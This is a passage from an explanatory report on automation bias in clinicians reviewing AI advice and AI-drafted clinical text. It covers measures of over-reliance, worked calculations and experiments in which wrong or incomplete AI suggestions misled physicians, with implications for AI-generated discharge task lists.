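| Missing tasks unnoticed | Missing tasks that nobody adds ÷ all missing tasks | Nobody arranges the lung scan |

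Right-to-wrong switching, also called "negative consultation", comes closest to showing that the advice caused the error, because the person had reached the right answer before seeing it. Rosbach and colleagues write that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed this measure in *Automation bias* (2011) because it separates automation bias from other causes of error.

The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold. The experts switched 38 times from a right answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues divide these 38 switches by all 560 assisted estimates and report an automation bias rate of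 about 7 per cent.

But such a switch was impossible for many of those 560 estimates, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong the first time. If, say, it was possible for only 190, the rate would be 38 ÷ 190, or 20 per cent. Readers comparing rates from different studies need to check the denominator of each. Some of the 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI. People can give a different answer two weeks later without any advice, and the experts didn't repeat the task alone for comparison.

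When a judgment is a number, researchers can measure influence more finely with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor would have chosen 40 mg of a diuretic, the software suggests 80 mg and she settles on 60 mg. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the suggestion. A weight of 0 means that she didn't move, and 1 means that she fully adopted the advice. The weight measures how much the software influenced her, but whether that influence helped depends on the correct dose.

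Both measures require a first judgment made without the software. For a task list, a clinician would have to read the letter and write her own list before seeing the proposed one. That is practical in a study, but in daily work it would cancel most of the time the software saves. It could also hide the narrowing effect of a list, because a doctor who has just read the whole letter is much more likely to know about the nodule.

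Counting the missing tasks that nobody adds can overstate automation bias, because doctors overlooked follow-up scans before they had this software. The clinic also needs to know how many tasks the same staff would miss without a list, since only the extra misses are due to automation. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies of automation bias reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition.

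A record that a reviewer opened the source does not prove that they checked the task against it. In the students' experiment, people who looked up the relevant medicine made fewer errors, but 45.9 per cent still followed a false alert after opening the reference that contradicted it. Even without alert software, 35 per cent missed the dangerous medicine after opening the right page. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* compares this to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people overlook something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere.

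### Why the acceptance rate isn't enough

The share of proposed tasks that reviewers accept is the easiest number to collect, but it can't by itself show over-reliance. In this made-up example, two reviewers each check the same 1,000 tasks, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right tasks accepted | 930 | 900 |
| Wrong tasks accepted | 20 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
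| Over-reliance | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 50 ÷ 50 = 100% |
| Under-reliance | 20 ÷ 950 = 2.1% | 50 ÷ 950 = 5.3% |

Reviewer B caught none of the errors and rejected 50 tasks that patients needed, but a manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would think the two reviewers were equally careful. Both reviewers' rates also happen to match the software's true accuracy of 95 per cent, so they look reassuring.

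Edit rates are also hard to interpret. A reviewer who rewrites "repeat potassium" as "recheck K+" has corrected nothing, while one who changes the due date from 19 March to 16 March may have prevented a late test. Like a low rate of caught errors, a fall in edits is ambiguous until somebody independently establishes which tasks were wrong. Neither rate counts tasks that were never proposed, so both could look excellent even if the clinic repeatedly missed scans.

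### Errors that remain after review

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much a better reviewer can achieve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed tasks are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, as Reviewer A did. Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 needed tasks are missing from the list and staff notice 30 per cent of those.

wrong tasks acted on = 50 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

needed tasks lost = 50 × (1 − 0.30) = 35

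The clinic now redesigns its review screen, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the wrong tasks. The number of wrong tasks acted on falls to 50 × 0.10 = 5, but the clinic still loses 35 needed tasks because the redesign doesn't affect tasks that aren't on the screen. Missing tasks make up seven-eighths of the 40 remaining errors.

| Wrong tasks caught | Missing tasks noticed | Wrong tasks acted on | Needed tasks lost | Total |
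|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 90% | 30% | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 5 | 40 | 45 |

The third row shows that reviewers would prevent as many errors as the new screen if they noticed twice as many missing tasks. In the last row, reviewers study the listed tasks so closely that they have less time for the letter, which cancels a third of the benefit.

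Like F1, these totals count every error equally. The balance also depends on the software. GPT-5.2 found 78.5 per cent of the action sentences in the discharge notes described earlier. If it missed tasks at the same rate as sentences, about 215 of every 1,000 tasks would be absent from the list, and staff who noticed 30 per cent of those would still miss about 150. The true number would probably be lower, because a letter often mentions the same task more than once.

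### False alarms and too little trust

People can also rely on software too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse. The best-known form of disuse in hospitals is alert fatigue, in which staff see so many needless warnings that they stop giving any of them proper attention.

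Even a fairly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous tasks are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 tasks are dangerous, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers will see 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A reviewer who dismisses them all will be right 11 times out of 12, but will let through all 9 dangerous tasks that the software flagged.

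Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same person on the same day. Dismissing a drug warning and signing a pended order each take one click, so a tired doctor who takes the quickest route through her inbox will do both, ignoring the software's warning but following its suggested order. A clinic that saw her override most warnings might wrongly conclude that she was too sceptical to approve a bad task.

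When the software is usually right, making reviewers more suspicious to counter automation bias can lead them to reject many tasks that patients need. Suppose Reviewer A becomes warier and rejects 45 of the 50 wrong tasks instead of 30, but also rejects 95 of the 950 right ones instead of 20. She has stopped 15 more wrong tasks and rejected 75 more that patients needed. Unless somebody restores the needed tasks, this is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong task does, on average, at least five times as much harm as losing a right one. That may be true of dose changes but probably not of blood tests.

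Real clinicians make both kinds of mistake. The pathology experts sometimes gave up right answers for wrong advice, but they were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, even when the AI was right. In the students' experiment, prescribing errors fell sharply when the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. Students who distrusted every alert would have lost that benefit. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that clinicians need help working out when the software is right, and that the methods researchers had tried by then had little success.

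## Experiments on clinicians given wrong advice

To measure how often wrong advice misleads clinicians, researchers need cases with a known answer and software that gets some of them wrong. Some researchers plant the errors, while others use a real system and count the mistakes it makes. Most of the experiments concern diagnosis, and none of those described here used a task list.

### The early experiments

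Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early studies of automation bias in health care. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary of that review, clinicians in several specialties changed right answers to follow wrong advice at rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that faulty decision support makes a wrong clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases without software would be wrong in about 25 with bad advice.

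In Lyell and colleagues' experiment with Australian medical students, correct alerts prevented prescribing errors, but wrong ones drew attention away from the dangerous medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, of which 12 out of 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, but it treats simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research rather than as proof.

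Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the software also explained its biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

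### Wrong advice for physicians who had been warned

One possible remedy is to teach clinicians how AI goes wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 participating physicians had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

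In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from marked the answers for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
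| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate how much each error lowered scores, because the second group received bad advice on only three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the average loss on a case with bad advice would be twice the overall difference, or about 28 points on the reasoning score.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than error-free advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped without being enough.

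### Wrong answers with convincing sources

When researchers plant errors, they also decide how plausible the errors are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) instead used the errors that a working system made on its own. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with citations to what it found.

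The study involved 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The 736 decisions divide as follows:

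| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Going by the published counts, CORA's answer was wrong for 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5 per cent). When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 per cent). When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 per cent) and changed to a wrong one in the other 17. The remaining 6 of the 23 harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, seem to have occurred when CORA's answer was also right, so wrong advice would not explain them.

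The physicians' behaviour varied greatly with whether they thought that a source supported CORA's answer:

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Paying attention to the sources was reasonable. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. But physicians lost most of their resistance to a wrong answer when a source appeared to support it.

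The numbers in the bottom row are small. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who was starting to doubt her own answer may have been more willing to read a source as supporting CORA's answer.

### Mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) checked for this by running their diagnostic system during every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some of them.

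Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the doctors saw none of this. They couldn't use other diagnostic aids in either group.

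The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was right in 74.6 per cent of consultations with AI and 62.3 per cent of those without it. This measure favours the AI, because a doctor can add a suggested diagnosis to her list without penalty. When only the first diagnosis counted, the figures were 57.0 and 47.8 per cent, and the difference could have been due to chance. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the system.

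The system's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those 51 (57 per cent). A match does not by itself show over-reliance, because doctors also made the same errors without seeing the suggestion. When the suggestion was hidden, the system was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 19 times (40 per cent).

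The adjusted difference between the two groups was 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to +37. Seeing the wrong suggestions may therefore have had a large effect or none. A hospital that counted only the 29 matches would probably blame the software for many mistakes its doctors would have made anyway.

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is more troubling because the advice both helped and harmed the same experts. The experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, estimated percentages of tumour cells in images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With AI, the experts' average error fell, for example from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

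A laboratory, though, needs to know whether the share is above or below the 25 per cent required for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts crossed this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The AI improved the estimates overall but led to more harmful than helpful changes across the threshold. A trial that reported only one of these results would misrepresent the software's value.

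### When the right answer isn't on the list

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, came closest to testing what happens when a list leaves out something important. They recruited 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of seniority, from doctors who had just finished residency to consultant haematologists (specialists in blood diseases). Each physician diagnosed five rare blood diseases from real admission records.

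The physicians first made a diagnosis on their own, then saw the ten diagnoses that ChatGPT-o1 considered most likely, and finally saw its analysis and reasoning. They could revise their diagnosis after each step. The list of ten improved their scores, but the reasoning made no clear further difference.

Yu and colleagues call an AI response "biased" if all ten suggestions miss the right diagnosis. They don't report how often this happened with the physicians' cases. In a separate test on 158 admission records, a preview version of the same model left the right diagnosis off its list about 30 per cent of the time.

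The odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high when the right diagnosis was missing as when it was present, though this estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to nearly 5,900). Showing the AI's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

The figure of 46 combines answers that got worse with answers that didn't change. A doctor who doesn't recognise a rare disease can't learn its name from a list that omits it, so her answer would probably stay the same. Much of the effect may therefore be a lack of help rather than harm. To measure the harm, one would need to know how many doctors first named the right disease and then dropped it because it wasn't on the list, but the published analysis doesn't separate those doctors from the rest.

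The physicians gave low ratings to the responses that lacked the right diagnosis, but only after Yu and colleagues had revealed it to them. The ratings therefore don't show that the physicians had noticed the omission without this help, which a reviewer in a clinic does not have.

*Augmentation or erosion?* includes a radiology reader study in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. The cancer was still in the image, just as the radiologist's advice about Mrs Pritchard's lung nodule was still in her records.

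### When the gain outweighs the harm

Good advice has an effect only if clinicians use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Later trials were more encouraging. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care in a 2025 trial but took longer. They also report that diagnoses improved in a 2026 trial, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician did.

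The net effect of AI depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often the clinician would have been right without it. Let e be the share of advice that is wrong and c the share of cases that the clinician gets right alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted right advice in about 64 per cent of the cases where it could help them, and gave up a right answer in about 35 per cent of the cases where wrong advice could mislead them. With those rates,

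change in accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − c) × 0.64 − e × c × 0.35

The first part is the gain from right advice, and the second is the loss from wrong advice. Suppose that a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time and the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time:

gain = 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.173

loss = 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.025

Her accuracy rises by about 15 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for other doctors and other software. The last column shows the error rate at which the gain and the loss cancel out.

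| Doctor right without AI | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 10% | AI wrong 30% | Gain and loss cancel out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +17.0 points | +14.8 | +6.1 | 44% |
| 90% | +4.5 | +2.6 | −5.0 | 17% |
| 95% | +1.4 | −0.4 | −7.7 | 9% |

Even rather poor software would help a doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time. But software that is wrong one time in ten would make a doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time slightly worse, because she makes few mistakes for it to correct and has many right answers that it could lead her to change.

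The calculation makes strong simplifications. It assumes that all doctors follow advice equally readily, although a doctor who is nearly always right would probably trust herself more. It also assumes that the software is equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard cases, but CORA was wrong on about 9 per cent of the questions that physicians had answered correctly and about 20 per cent of those they hadn't. With CORA's actual error rate, the formula predicts an improvement of 13.3 points, compared with the 11.8 that Chanda and colleagues observed.

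The formula also weights every change equally. If wrong advice leads to a dangerous dose and right advice mostly prevents needless appointments, patients could be worse off even though accuracy rises.

The consultation experiment gives some support to the idea that AI helps less on easy cases. Cusacovich and colleagues divided the cases into four groups by difficulty, and AI raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest group and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. But they measured difficulty by how well doctors did without AI, which exaggerates this pattern. Some cases counted as easy partly because the doctors without AI were lucky, and the doctors with AI couldn't be expected to have the same luck.

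### Experience, time pressure and training

Less experienced doctors often gain the most from AI. In Yu and colleagues' study, doctors who had just finished residency and senior doctors from other specialties improved significantly, but haematologists did not. The differences between the four groups were no longer significant once everyone had seen the list. Cusacovich and colleagues also found the largest gains among the doctors who did worst without AI, though luck may have affected this grouping as well.

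But inexperience also makes it harder to recognise bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy well below its level without AI. According to the review, correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely. That must mean ten times the odds, rather than ten times the probability, if the professionals were right more than a tenth of the time without AI.

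Reliance seems to fall gradually with experience. Rosbach and colleagues scored the pathology experts' reliance from 0 to 1, using a version of the weight-of-advice measure. In their statistical model, experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than 5 years. Only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

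The evidence on wrong advice is a reason for caution about giving the task list to a clinic's most junior reviewers because of the gains, since the people the software helps most may also be the least able to correct it. Confidence is not a good guide either. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts felt more confident with AI than without it, and that those who felt more confident when using it also relied on it more.

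There is less evidence on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Bad advice turned right answers into wrong ones in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in the same number without it. Those wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also moved slightly closer to the AI's estimates overall under the countdown, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.48.

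Time pressure in a clinic comes from the number of patients still waiting, which a countdown doesn't imitate well. Cusacovich and colleagues found a hint that AI helped less when doctors had handled more cases in the previous two hours, but chance could explain it. Consultations with AI also lasted 35 seconds longer on average. An editorial about Jabbour and colleagues' study, which AuntMinnieEurope quotes, predicted that clinicians' usual time pressure would make automation bias worse. That is plausible, but these experiments don't show how much worse.

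The trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of training don't make physicians immune to bad advice. A warning about the particular case may add some protection. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

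### Planted errors and invented patients

The experiments differ greatly in how often the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions (30%) | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases (50%) in one group | Planted |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%) | The software's own |
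| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 consultations with AI (36%) | The software's own |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | The software's own |

Researchers plant many errors in the advice because otherwise they would need far more cases. If the advice were wrong 5 per cent of the time, a physician would have to work through an average of 60 cases to encounter three errors, which isn't feasible in a 75-minute trial.

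The high error rate in these trials makes the results hard to apply to everyday use. It exaggerates the total harm, because a clinic would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong half the time. It may also understate how likely a clinician is to accept any one error in a clinic, because someone who has just caught two mistakes will probably look harder for a third.

The plausibility of the errors matters at least as much as their number. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer 8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer had no convincing source and 65 per cent of the time when it had one. The same physicians could look careful or reckless depending on how convincing the planted errors were, so an over-reliance rate from one trial can't be generalised to all doctors.

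Whether clinicians form their own answer before seeing the AI's can also affect the result. Chanda and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both asked physicians to commit to an answer first, which gave them an opinion to defend. Chanda and colleagues also required their physicians to judge every source. A reviewer who sees the AI's task list first and doesn't have to open the sources might accept more errors.

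Written cases, or vignettes, let researchers test how physicians respond to dangerous advice without harming anyone. A hospital could not ethically plant errors in advice about real patients to find out how many its doctors would accept. With vignettes, every participant also sees the same patient, and the researchers know the right answer. Random assignment lets them attribute differences in the participants' responses to the advice.

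A vignette usually puts everything relevant on a page or two, so it doesn't test whether the doctor would have searched the chart. She also can't phone the patient or ask a nurse, and no one else can catch her mistake. In practice, a pharmacist might question a wrong dose, while a clerk might book a needless appointment without questioning it, so an experiment that ends when the doctor submits an answer can't show how much harm would reach the patient.

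The spoken consultations in Madrid were more realistic because the doctors had to decide what to ask, but software played the patients. Cusacovich and colleagues later checked the transcripts and found that the simulated patient departed from its role in 16 of the 260 consultations. Leaving those out made little difference to the main result.

### Which findings apply to task lists

Wrong advice misled clinicians in several specialties, with old and new kinds of software. It would probably mislead reviewers of task lists too, so a clinic should expect them to approve some wrong tasks. The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to task lists, because deciding whether a patient needs a clotting test is very different from diagnosing a rare blood disease, and often much easier.

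That ease could be a problem. A doctor reading Mrs Pritchard's discharge letter would order the potassium test nearly every time without help, so the software can add little to accuracy on that task. The doctor would almost certainly not have ordered the clotting test, so there the software can only do harm. As the calculation showed, software needs a lower error rate to be worthwhile when the clinician is already good at the task. It may still be worthwhile if it saves enough time, but these experiments measured accuracy, not the value of that time.

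The finding about sources probably applies best to task lists. A link to the source makes a task easier to check, but it can also make a wrong task more convincing. A reviewer who follows the link from Mrs Pritchard's clotting test to the old medication list will find the word "warfarin" and may think she has checked the task properly.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns tasks that the AI leaves out. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice, yet these trials mainly tested incorrect advice rather than omissions. The experiments on rare blood diseases, missed cancers and unflagged medicines suggest that people do less well when software fails to mention something important, but none involved a follow-up task hidden in a long letter.

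Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of doctors a discharge letter that mentions a lung nodule, and another group the same letter with a task list that leaves out the follow-up scan. If fewer doctors in the second group ordered the scan, the list would have caused the difference. Some doctors should get a complete list, because a list that includes the scan might prevent more omissions than an incomplete one causes.

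## What happens when clinicians review AI output in daily work

No published study appears to have tested how clinicians review an AI-generated task list that assigns each task to a care role. Many of these tools are new, and some, such as UCSF's proposed checklist, are still plans.

The closest evidence comes from software that drafts text for a clinician to check. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the note, while other tools draft replies to patients' messages or summarise a hospital stay. Checking these drafts is much like reviewing a task list, because both require comparing what the software wrote with what is true of the patient.

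Scribe notes are probably easier to check than task lists because the clinician was in the room and remembers the conversation. The doctor who reviews Mrs Pritchard's list didn't treat her in hospital and may know only what the letter says about her stay. If clinicians miss errors in notes of their own consultations, they will probably miss more in tasks drawn from someone else's letter.

### How much clinicians change

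Clinicians usually change little in an AI scribe's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 7,545 notes from live use, 960 of which had data on how many words the physician kept. In those 960, physicians changed a median of 9.0 per cent of the words and left 143 notes (14.9 per cent) unchanged. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes another medical group, where clinicians reported that 104 of 494 notes (21.1 per cent) needed no editing. Only 39 notes needed changes to more than half of the text.

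A note may go unedited because it is perfect or because nobody read it properly. The same clinicians gave 86.6 per cent of the 494 notes a high rating for accuracy, but errors they overlooked wouldn't have lowered their ratings. The amount of editing also varies widely between people. In the group with 7,545 notes, one physician changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another changed 69.3 per cent. Specialty explains some of this variation, since the median was 8.3 per cent in family practice and 34.4 per cent in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). Personal habit probably explains some of the rest.

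*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 consultations and sorted the edits into overlapping categories. Orders, such as procedures and laboratory tests, were the most common at 40.0 per cent, followed by symptoms (30.3), prescriptions (27.3) and diagnoses (25.9). Style changes accounted for only 7.2 per cent. Clinicians therefore most often corrected the kind of content found in a task list. Where a scribe also queues orders, the clinic needs to make sure that doctors who correct the note also correct the queued order.

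Drafted replies to patients have done worse than AI scribes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. A reply may need more work because the clinician still has to decide what to advise, whereas a scribe mostly records decisions the clinician has already stated aloud.

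In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician checked 100 AI drafts from Stanford's message system and found errors in 57, nearly all of them involving clinical reasoning. The error rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers chose the 100 so that checking software had already found an error in about half of them, while the software found errors in only about 22 per cent of a larger set of 1,570. The physician also checked the drafts before clinicians had edited them, so the count doesn't show how many mistakes reached patients.

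A task list partly resembles both kinds of draft. Copying "repeat potassium in one week" from a letter is like a scribe's work. Proposing a follow-up scan because a radiologist mentioned a nodule is closer to drafting advice, so reviewers should expect to correct such tasks more often.

### Fewer edits and more errors

A study at NYU Langone Health in New York shows that a low edit rate can go together with more errors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay, for each of 100 admissions from December 2023. The patient's own clinicians wrote one version, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, working inside the electronic record, wrote the other.

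Ten resident doctors then improved both versions without being told who or what had written them. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and 3 minutes to edit each version.

| | AI version | Physician version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, as estimated by software | 2.4% | 4.9% |
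| Average length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |

Eight senior doctors compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the AI versions more complete and about equally concise and readable. But the AI versions contained more invented or mistaken statements. The judges preferred the physician version on this point in 52 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they considered the physician version only slightly better.

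Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI versions were better to begin with. But the extra errors suggest that the residents may have checked polished text less carefully. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody counted the errors before editing. If the AI drafts had contained 10 errors and the physicians' drafts 5, and the residents had removed 60 per cent of each, 4 errors would have remained in the AI versions and 2 in the others, even without automation bias. The paper lists automation bias, the instructions to the model and the design of the study among the possible causes.

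Small and colleagues acknowledge that three minutes may also have been too short. The residents weren't caring for these patients, so they were less likely to notice a false statement than a doctor who had seen the patient that morning. The reviewer of a discharge task list often has the same disadvantage, so this study is more relevant to task lists than most studies of scribes are.

Some of the errors arose because older models, unlike newer ones, couldn't take in the notes from a whole hospital stay at once. The tool summarised the notes and then summarised the summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital has since linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from. It also planned a randomised trial of how the tool affects the quality of notes and the time clinicians spend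 on them.

The AI versions also more consistently covered why the patient came in, what the hospital did and how the problem resolved. This completeness is important because, if a task list has the same effect, it could prompt a hurried doctor to arrange a listed task she would otherwise have forgotten.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Reading the source, comparing it with the software's output, correcting the mistakes and signing the result is called verification work. It takes time that nobody had to spend before the software arrived, so a clinic saves time only if

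time to do the job unaided > time to check + time to correct

For a task list, the result depends mainly on whether the reviewer reads the letter. Suppose Mrs Pritchard's doctor would need five minutes to read the discharge letter and one minute to write down the tasks. With the software, the doctor can follow the links for the four proposed tasks in a minute and a half and make corrections in another half minute.

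| What the doctor does | Time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the letter and writes the list herself | 6 minutes | None |
| Checks only the four proposed tasks | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reads the whole letter and corrects the list | 5.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

These times are made up, but the same pattern will appear wherever reading takes longer than writing. Nearly all the time saved comes from not reading the letter, where she would have found the lung nodule. A clinic that counts on the four minutes is therefore accepting that its doctors will rarely notice missing tasks.

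*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot of software that drafts reports on whether patients with long-term illnesses are following their treatment. Doctors in the pilot checked everything the software drafted. Each section of a report explains what happened, why it matters and what to do next, with the relevant chart beside the text so the physician can check a claim without opening another screen. The software also labels cases by urgency, and automatically marks a case as urgent if the patient has missed an essential check such as a daily blood pressure reading.

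Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports. They changed about 8.3 per cent of the content, raised one minor concern and found no serious safety problem. They also compared the drafts with their own manual work, which usually takes at least 15 minutes per report. On a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "the same as now", they gave the drafts an average of 4.86 for overall quality and 4.79 for time and effort saved.

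Zhang and colleagues conclude that reviewing took about as long as writing. They call this the "accountability paradox" and explain that physicians check the whole report, however accurate it is, because they remain answerable for it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The time result rests on physicians' ratings rather than measured times, and physicians' average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. Fourteen of the 24 cases were also urgent, and physicians trying a new tool on urgent patients are likely to be more careful than usual.

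The two parts of the report that most resemble a task list received the lowest of the 12 ratings: the recommended interventions (4.42) and the identification of critical tasks (4.62). The description of how well the patient was following treatment was rated highest (5.25), so the software was apparently better at describing the past than at proposing next steps.

### How much editing a draft saves

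In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians would have to edit AI-drafted replies to patients. They collected about 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American hospital system and used most of them to train models. For the evaluation, software compared each AI draft sentence by sentence with a reply that a clinician had written, and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete.

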